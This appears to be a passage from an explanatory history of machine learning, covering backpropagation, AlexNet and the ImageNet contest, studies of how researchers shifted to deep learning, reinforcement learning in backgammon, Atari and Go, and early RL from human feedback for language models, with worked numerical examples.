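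Hall and colleagues found that semantics' share of research had shrunk, which supports Church's claim that the turn to statistics left less room for other work. His case for linguistics has held up less well as a guide to engineering. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, and researchers largely overcame that limit with larger learned models. The transformer, for example, can relate words anywhere in a passage, and it learns to do so from text without a hand-written grammar.

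## The 2012 ImageNet result and the spread of neural networks

Neural networks are the larger models that overcame the limits of trigrams. Researchers had known how to train networks with several layers since the 1980s, but most paid little attention to them until 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet contest for naming objects in photographs.

### Backpropagation and its early limits

The artificial neuron described earlier corrects its weights by comparing its sum with a target. The units in the middle of a network have no targets, because nobody knows what they should output. Backpropagation instead starts from the error in the final output and works backward to find how much each weight affected it.

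Take a tiny network with one input, one middle unit and one output (the numbers are invented). The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.4. The middle unit outputs 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the network outputs 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The right answer is 1, so the output is 0.8 too low. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because that weight multiplies the middle unit's 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises it by only 0.4 times as much, because the effect has to pass through the second weight. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to its effect and to the error. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are

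$$\Delta w_1 = 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.032, \qquad \Delta w_2 = 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.040$$

The network now outputs 0.532 × 0.440, or about 0.23, which is slightly closer to 1. Training repeats this step many times over many examples.

Paul Werbos set out the idea of backpropagation in a doctoral thesis in 1974. The best-known paper on it, published by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986, popularised the method, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, joined Bell Labs in 1988 and used backpropagation to train networks that read handwriting. By the mid-1990s banks were using them to read the amounts on checks.

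LeCun's networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filter at every position in an image. Suppose a row of six pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The result is 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, which marks the edge. If the edge moves, the 9 moves with it. The filter needs only two weights, −1 and 1, whereas a layer that joined all six pixels to all five outputs would need 30. In a real network, backpropagation finds the weights.

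Digits are easy to classify because there are only ten classes and the images are small and simple. Deeper networks for harder images ran into a problem that researchers had identified by the early 1990s. Backpropagation multiplies the correction at each layer by a factor that includes the slope of the unit's output curve. Most networks of the time put each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, ten such layers shrink the correction to at most 0.25¹⁰, about a millionth, and the early layers hardly learn. Later networks used a unit that outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the slope is 1 whenever the unit is active. Dotan and Milli note in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) that many consider this change essential to the revival of deep learning.

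The datasets were also too small. Caltech 101, one of the first standard collections for image recognition, usually provided 15 to 30 training images per class. With so few examples, support vector machines were a sensible choice.

### The contest

ImageNet removed the shortage of data. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced this collection of photographs in 2009 and hired workers online to check the labels. Skeptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one well. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

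The annual contest, which began in 2010, used a subset of ImageNet. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report that the first year's data had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the established contest on which they modelled theirs, had 19,737 images in 20 categories that year. Each ImageNet photograph had one correct label, and a program could make five guesses for each photograph. Its "top-5 error" is the percentage of test images for which all five guesses were wrong, which would be 99.5% for random guessing.

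The results for 2015 and 2017 in this table come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the rest come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The team counts include teams that entered only the contest's other tasks.

| Year | Teams | Winning entry | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8% |
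| 2012 | 6 | SuperVision | Deep network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | Deep networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | GoogLeNet | Deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | – | ResNet | Deep network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | – | SENet | Deep network | 2.25% |

SuperVision was the only deep learning entry in 2012. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than Xerox's the year before. The organisers had changed some of the categories, so the two years' results are not strictly comparable, but progress with the older methods had clearly slowed.

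By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks. Some had switched from other methods, including the University of Oxford's group, which used hand-designed features and a support vector machine in 2012 and had an error rate of 27.0%. In 2014 it came second with a deep network and an error rate of 7.3%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. By then the best programs made fewer mistakes than a trained person, who gets about 5% wrong, but only at choosing labels from the contest's list.

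### The winning network

SuperVision, a team from the University of Toronto, built the network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, the last of which gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network had 60 million parameters, or adjustable weights.

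The network had 50 weights for each of its roughly 1.2 million training images, enough that it could memorise them and do badly on new photographs. To prevent this, the team used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in some layers for each image during training, so no unit could rely on particular others being there. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs.

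Training AlexNet took far more arithmetic than an ordinary processor could do in a reasonable time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, can do thousands of similar calculations at once. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs to do other work. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes CUDA and ImageNet as niche developments until AlexNet brought them together with neural networks. The team trained the network on two gaming GPUs for five to six days.

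Accounts of the result give different error rates, mostly because the team reported several. A single network had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered it to 16.4%, the best result using only the contest's data. A version also trained on other ImageNet photographs reached 15.3%. These last two results beat the runner-up by 9.8 and 10.9 percentage points, so Hao's "more than 10" fits only the second. For the 2010 test images, the paper gives a top-5 error of 17.0%, but the abstract on the conference's website still has 18.9%.

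### Features that nobody designed

The rival programs also learned from data, but only in their last stages. Oxford's 2012 entry began with SIFT, a formula that describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. Researchers had designed SIFT by hand so that the description would change little if an object was larger or rotated. The program then combined the descriptions of all the patches into one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and a support vector machine learned to classify these lists.

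AlexNet took the red, green and blue values of the pixels as input. Its first layer learned filters that respond to edges at various angles and to patches of colour, which is roughly the kind of information SIFT records. Later layers combined these into more complicated patterns, and nobody specified in advance which patterns would be useful.

The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* that when he started graduate school, just before deep learning took over, theorists talked as if progress depended on the learning algorithm. People who worked with real data, he recalls, used to say that one great hand-made feature was worth more than any difference between algorithms. If they were right, designing features by hand was the bottleneck, which helps explain why automating it made such a difference.

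### Before and after the contest

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton say in their review *Deep learning* (2015) that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber disputes this in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. His team in Switzerland had trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won a traffic sign contest in 2011 with half the error rate of people and a third that of the nearest competing program. The team won four computer vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012.

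All these researchers had a stake in who got the credit. The earlier wins show that AlexNet was not the first strong result from a GPU-trained network, but the ImageNet entries for 2013 suggest that it persuaded many more people than they had. The size of the ImageNet task probably explains much of the difference. Recognizing traffic signs is a fairly narrow problem, while a program that can tell apart 1,000 kinds of object might cope with photographs in general.

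Deep networks were already changing speech recognition before the contest, so ImageNet cannot have started the whole revival. In November 2012, groups from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint account of several years' work with deep networks. They kept the hidden Markov model but now used a network to estimate which of the model's states each slice of sound came from.

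In 2014, Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained a neural network to translate English sentences into French. This single network replaced both the translation model and the separate language model in IBM's formula. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. LeCun and colleagues had already listed drug discovery and genomics among the fields that deep learning had improved, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.

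### Which researchers changed direction

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied how established researchers responded. They identified the 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at both conferences from 2003 to 2022.

Bao and colleagues measured persistence by how closely a researcher's papers in one year resembled that person's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model trained on scientific papers turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the score was the similarity between these lists. Comparing one new paper with thirty old ones would distort the result, so they drew equal-sized random samples 1,000 times and averaged the scores. The average persistence was 41.

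They measured output in papers per year at the two conferences. For citations, they ranked each paper from 0 to 100 against the others at the same conference that year. They compared each researcher mainly with the same person in other years, so permanent differences in talent cannot by themselves explain the result. They also adjusted for changes that affected everyone and for the number and standing of coauthors.

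Before 2013, persistence had almost no relation to citation rank. From 2013 onward, each additional 10 points of persistence was associated with a citation rank 1.77 points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year. The difference in citation rank was near zero until 2015 and then grew, reaching 2.76 points per 10 points of persistence in 2022.

This citation penalty is modest, and the full model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. Part of the penalty reflects the popularity of topics, since it shrank by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar careers before 2013, one more persistent than the other. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence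 that persistent researchers publish more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are cited less.

Researchers who published more were slower to change direction. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence. Members of large or long-standing teams also changed less. Bao and colleagues report the same for researchers with highly cited work, but the difference is tiny, at 0.15 points of persistence for every 10 points of citation rank. The slow adapters were mainly prolific researchers, who had a reason to carry on because persistence was still associated with publishing more papers.

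A researcher who had worked on neural networks since 1990 and continued would score as persistent, so a high score does not mean that someone rejected them. Someone who moved from neural networks to another method would score as adaptable. Researchers whose work was already close to deep learning before 2013 published more afterwards, and they seem to have changed slightly less than others because they had less reason to.

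Another limitation is that many of the researchers in the study stopped publishing. The number who published fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of this drop is expected, because the group included only people who had published by 2012, and many graduate students never publish again. Those who stopped tended to be junior, with few papers and few citations. The main citation estimate covers only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, since someone with a single year of papers has no earlier work to compare. Newcomers probably wrote much of the later deep learning research, but the study excludes them.

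### Luck, computing power and values

The most obvious explanation for the timing is that neural networks needed large datasets and fast chips, which researchers lacked until about 2010. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argues more generally that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. He argues that general methods that can use more computing power work better in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

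In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, beat systems that used carefully designed ones. The result does not show that human knowledge is useless, because AlexNet still relied on some, though much less than its rivals did. It used convolution, which builds in the human assumption that an edge should count as an edge wherever it appears in the picture.

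Sara Hooker reads the same history less favorably in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, give the GPU as an example. Engineers developed it for video games, and it happened to suit the matrix multiplications that neural networks require. Neural networks' success then attracted money for more data and better chips.

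Sutton and Hooker agree that computing power was decisive, but they disagree on whether it gives every method a fair chance. If cheaper computing helps all general methods about equally, the method that won was probably the best. But if the gains come from a particular chip, methods that need a different kind of calculation may never be properly tested. The long gap between backpropagation in 1986 and AlexNet in 2012 supports Hooker, since it shows that a good idea can look like a bad one for decades. It is harder to show that a better idea is being overlooked now. Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies other approaches to AI, hopes his work will have the same luck as backpropagation, but it has not yet produced a result like AlexNet's.

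Dotan and Milli argue that the shift to deep learning also changed how researchers judge a method. Suppose that an older method has an error rate of 20% and a deep network 35% when both are trained on 1,000 images, but 12% and 5% when they are trained on a million (these figures are invented). Neither method is better in general, so researchers have to decide which test matters, and after 2012 they increasingly chose the one with more data. They also accepted methods that needed much more computing. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis in which the computing used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards, or roughly an elevenfold increase each year.

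In their view, this choice involves social and political values, whether or not researchers notice. Expensive computing favors rich companies and uses a lot of energy, and large datasets about people put privacy at risk. Someone who cared more about these problems could reasonably rank the methods differently.

Like DARPA's speech tests, a contest indeed cannot settle how much accuracy should count. But their argument explains the later growth of deep learning better than its first success. Three people at a university built AlexNet using two gaming cards, so in 2012 the method did not yet favor rich companies. The researchers who switched in 2013 did not need new values, because their contest was still scored on accuracy and a different method had won it by a wide margin in 2012.

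### Whether research became narrower

If money and attention go to one method, researchers might stop exploring others. Klinger and colleagues looked for this effect in AI papers on arXiv. They used a topic model to measure the diversity of topics in several ways, and compared papers involving private companies with the rest.

One simple measure of diversity is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. With four topics that each have a quarter of the papers, the chance is 75%. If one topic grows to 70% and the other three have 10% each, it falls to

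$$1 - (0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2) = 0.48$$

As with a falling share, this does not mean that anyone abandoned a topic.

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI research had stagnated in recent years, a weaker result than their title suggests. Still, the number of papers was growing quickly, and one might have expected so many new researchers to work on a wider range of topics.

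Companies' research was less diverse than universities' and had more influence. Companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and did less work than universities on other AI methods, the ethical and social effects of AI, and applications such as health. This pattern is consistent with companies steering the field but doesn't prove it. Companies with large datasets and data centres have good reason to work on methods that use them, and other researchers may cite the results because they are useful.

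The study appeared in January 2022, before ChatGPT. In 2023, Andrew Gordon Wilson complained in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* of "too much of a herd mentality in research". The count by Méndez Isla and colleagues reaches 2025, but it measures how often papers name each technique, not how diverse their topics are. Still, it shows a move from convolutional networks to language models, which suggests that researchers remained willing to leave a dominant technique.

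## Reinforcement learning in games, 1992 to 2019

A year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, DeepMind used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a similar convolutional network to play video games. RL had already produced one famous success, in backgammon, with a much smaller neural network.

### Rewards that come later

The mail program described earlier got a reward after every message, and its choice of folder had no effect on which message came next. In a game, each move changes the position, and the reward for a good move may come much later. In an Atari video game, the state is the image on the screen, an action is a joystick movement, and the reward is any change in the score.

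The value of an action is the total reward the player can expect after taking it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a point three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73 points now. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the discounted total from step *t* to the end of the game at step *T* as

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

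*Q(s, a)* stands for the highest total a player can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. A program that knew every *Q* could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one. Q-learning starts from guesses and corrects them after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new state and α is the step size. The middle term adds the program's own estimate of the best it can do from the new state. The mail program used the same formula without that term.

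Take an invented game with three positions. The right move in each position leads to the next, and the right move in the third earns one point and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the first game, only the last move earns anything, so its estimate rises to 0.5. In the second game, the right move in the second position still earns no reward, but it leads to a position now worth 0.5:

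$$0 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0) = 0.225$$

| After game | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The value of the point spreads backward one position per game. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because the program learns from the difference between one prediction and the next.

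### TD-Gammon

A table of estimates works for three positions but not for backgammon, which has more than 10²⁰. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used a neural network instead. In an early paper, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he examined whether temporal difference learning could work on complex problems. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the resulting program.

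TD-Gammon's network estimates the chances of four outcomes, a normal or a double win for either side. After each roll of the dice, the program scores every position it could move to and chooses the best. During training it played both sides, and after each move it changed every weight *w* by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

*Y_t* is the network's estimate at move *t*. Backpropagation calculates the last term, which is the effect of the weight on the estimate at move *k*. λ sets how much of each correction reaches earlier positions. If λ is 0.7, the previous position gets 70% of the correction and the one before that gets 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

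The network began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60. It still learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on expert games with hand-made features. When he gave the new network those features too, it far surpassed every earlier backgammon program.

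| Version | Opponents | Games | Points won or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players, two of them former world champions | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 |

The strongest versions of TD-Gammon used hand-made features and looked a move ahead, and they still narrowly lost all three series. Mnih and colleagues were therefore too generous when they later described the program as superhuman and as having learned entirely by RL and self-play. But Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, thought it judged positions far better than he did. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favored a different move, and by 1995 slotting had almost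 disappeared from tournaments.

### Why few researchers followed

Early attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro gave two reasons why it might be. The dice lead the program to explore a wide range of positions without a separate mechanism for exploration. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions, whereas a small change in a chess position can turn a win into a loss.

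Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a backgammon network without temporal-difference learning, the method Tesauro had used. They made small random changes to the network's weights and had the changed network play the original. If the changed network won, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the winner's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped Tesauro's program but was not essential, and attributed more of its success to self-play and to backgammon itself, in which a lucky roll can reverse the likely outcome until late in the game.

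Their experiment shows that a crude method can learn decent backgammon, but it doesn't explain how TD-Gammon learned to play nearly as well as the best humans. It also added to doubts about whether TD-Gammon's success would carry over to other games.

Networks also posed a mathematical problem because the same weights affect many estimates, whereas changing one estimate in a table leaves the others alone. Suppose that one position has the estimate *w*, the next has 2*w*, and neither leads to any reward, so both estimates should be zero. If *w* is 1 and γ is 0.9, Q-learning moves the first estimate towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. That raises *w*, which raises the second estimate and therefore the target. If the program keeps training on the first position and never on the second, *w* grows without limit. Most RL researchers kept to linear estimates, which are weighted sums of features, because these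 came with better guarantees against such growth.

### DeepMind's Atari system

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues returned to Tesauro's approach with hardware two decades newer and a convolutional network. They called the system a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input was the last four screens it had sampled, because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. Each screen was shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. The network had one output for each possible action, which estimated that action's *Q*. At first the program chose all its actions at random. Over the first million frames it gradually switched to choosing the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time.

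Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order gets very little variety. Its own choices also affect its data. If it currently tends to move left, most of its new examples will come from the left of the screen. DQN therefore stored its last million frames and trained on random batches of 32 stored moves, a method called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when DeepMind switched off experience replay in the 2015 version.

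The 2015 version also added a target network, a second copy of the network whose weights the program updates only occasionally. This copy estimates the value of the next state. In the example with *w* and 2*w*, this copy would hold the target at 1.8 until the next update. The estimates would still grow, but more slowly, so a target network makes runaway growth less likely but doesn't rule it out.

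The 2013 paper tested seven games, with the same network and almost identical settings for each.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier RL method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
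| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier RL methods on every game, even though those methods used hand-made descriptions of the screen. It beat the human expert on three. The games where it fell far short of the expert need plans that bring results only after a long time.

The 2015 version played 49 games. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, it beat earlier RL methods on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of the human level on 29. DeepMind measured that level on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%:

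$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

By this formula, the 2013 scores are 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest. A system described as "human-level" across many games can therefore perform very differently from one game to another.

The 2015 system scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take many correct actions before earning any points. If reaching the first reward took ten correct choices in a row from 18 actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got substantially better results by starting the program from points that human players had reached. This worked around the exploration problem, but the program no longer learned without human help. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a system from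 2020 that succeeded across 57 games.

### AlphaGo

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs looked ahead through possible moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Nobody had managed to write a good enough formula for Go.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced the formula with learning. A policy network was first trained on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely.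 The retrained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the winner of a Go game from a single position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same winner. The team fixed this by training it on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game.

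AlphaGo used these networks to guide a tree search. It repeatedly followed a line of play from the current position, each time choosing the move with the highest sum of its average result so far, *Q*, and a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{P}{1+N}$$

*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is how many times the search has already tried it. Suppose that move A has a *Q* of 0.50, a *P* of 0.60 and an *N* of 9, while move B has a *Q* of 0.45, a *P* of 0.30 and an *N* of 1. If the bonus equals *P*/(1 + *N*), A scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the search tries B. At the end of each line of moves, AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. After thousands of these trials, it played the move it had tried most often.

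Searching a tree of possible moves is an old technique, and it is symbolic because the program applies rules that people supplied. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, a version that dates from 2006. It was a hybrid, because learned networks guided this symbolic search and evaluated positions. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's chess program Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov.

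RL contributed to the match results mostly indirectly, by producing the games from which the value network learned. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the one that RL had improved, probably because human players consider a wider range of good moves.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none on 5–9 October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, which some experts had thought was at least a decade away. The version that played the match ran on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, far more than the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

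### What AlphaGo Zero removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017 by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo trained without human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself. Unlike AlphaGo, it used no hand-made features or quick simulated games, and it had one network instead of two. It still used the rules of Go, the grid shape and symmetries of the board, and tree search.

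The search became the network's teacher. For each position, the network gives move probabilities **p** and a predicted result *v*. The search then explores 1,600 lines of play and produces better probabilities **π**. Once the game is over and the result *z* is known, training reduces the loss

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, so if the network gave a move 20% and the search gave it 60%, training pushes the network's figure up. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the search provides better targets for the next round.

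After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. That result does not isolate the effect of training without human games, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting training. In this test, RL did better than imitation alone, though a program could still benefit from starting with human games and then using RL.

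The search remained important. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, scored 5,185 on DeepMind's rating scale with the search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Even without the search, it scored close to the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144).

### Growth in RL research

Hao's arXiv count shows reinforcement learning (RL) growing in the few years before 2018. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) also charts growth in RL publications per year, using Google Scholar searches, and links the interest to results in robotics, Go, Atari and other video games.

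Google Scholar covers every discipline, including psychology and neuroscience, where researchers also use the phrase "reinforcement learning". The chart also gives raw counts, not RL's share of the literature. It stops in 2017, so it doesn't show whether growth continued, stalled or reversed between then and 2023. Answering that would require RL's yearly share of accepted papers at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

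### Random seeds, data and simulators

Henderson and colleagues mainly examined how far published results in deep reinforcement learning (RL) could be trusted. Deep RL uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights and to explore, and a "seed" determines which random numbers the program gets. Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016), enough to be mistaken for the results of different algorithms.

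There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a few splits will look very uneven by luck. A researcher who does only five runs can't tell whether their results were lucky. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers reported only their best runs.

Scores depended on the implementation as well as the random seed. Three published programs for the algorithm TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size. The choice of task could also reverse a ranking. Another algorithm, DDPG, scored about four times as much as TRPO on HalfCheetah but only a seventh as much on a simulated swimming task.

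Variation between random seeds undermines claims that one algorithm is slightly better than another, but it hardly affects AlphaGo's results, where the margins were huge. Henderson and colleagues also tested only simulated movement tasks, where the problem has persisted. *GzDRL* (2026) found that five runs of a hovering task with the same seed gave matching learning curves, while five with different seeds spread widely.

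Deep RL also needed far more practice than people do. DQN trained on each game for 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed, while the human expert practiced for about two hours. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, which would take more than 550 years to play at an hour each.

A computer can play games that fast because it can simulate them completely. Tesauro warned in 1995 that robots and financial trading might lack this advantage, since a robot has to work with real motors and a trader may have only a fixed set of past prices. A program can train in a simulator instead, but it may come to depend on the simulator's quirks. Mnih and colleagues describe an evolutionary method whose strategies exploited design flaws in several Atari games and would probably have failed if the games had varied slightly.

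DeepMind tested DQN and AlphaGo on the same games it had trained them on, so their scores are not evidence of how well such systems would work in the physical world. Silver and colleagues point out that algorithms very similar to those developed for games later worked in robotics, industrial control and online recommendations. But AlphaGo Zero's search relied on perfect knowledge of the rules, and a robot has no equally exact model of friction, worn parts or the people around it.

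## Reinforcement learning applied to language models, 2017 to 2026

Reinforcement learning can use a game's score as the reward, but no formula can measure how helpful a written reply is. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to learn the reward from people's judgments. In the same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models. OpenAI combined the two ideas. By 2024, developers were also rewarding language models for answers that a program could check.

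### Transformers and pretraining

A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its main operation, attention, mixes information between these lists. For the token it is working on, the network uses learned weights to give every token so far a relevance score *s*. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

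After "the keys to the old cabinet", the next word should be "are". If "keys" scores 2 and "cabinet" scores 0, and we ignore the other words for simplicity, "keys" gets 88% of the weight and "cabinet" 12%, so the prediction depends mostly on the plural word. A real transformer repeats this step in many layers, with several sets of scores in each.

Pretraining sets the network's weights by training it to predict the next word from the words before it, the same task IBM gave its trigram models. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "are" and the network gave it a probability of 20%, the penalty is 1.61. At 50%, it is 0.69. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

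However, a pretrained model only continues text. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with a second question, as in an exam paper.

### RL from human feedback

Christiano and colleagues first tried their method on simulated robots and Atari games. To teach a robot a backflip, they showed a person two short clips of its movements and asked which was better. These choices trained a reward model, a second network that gives each clip a number *r*. The chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

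$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. If the person then picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, applied the method to GPT-3 in three stages. First, the model learned to imitate good replies that contractors had written to prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model. In the last stage, RL adjusted the language model so that its replies earned higher rewards. People preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.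 ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method.

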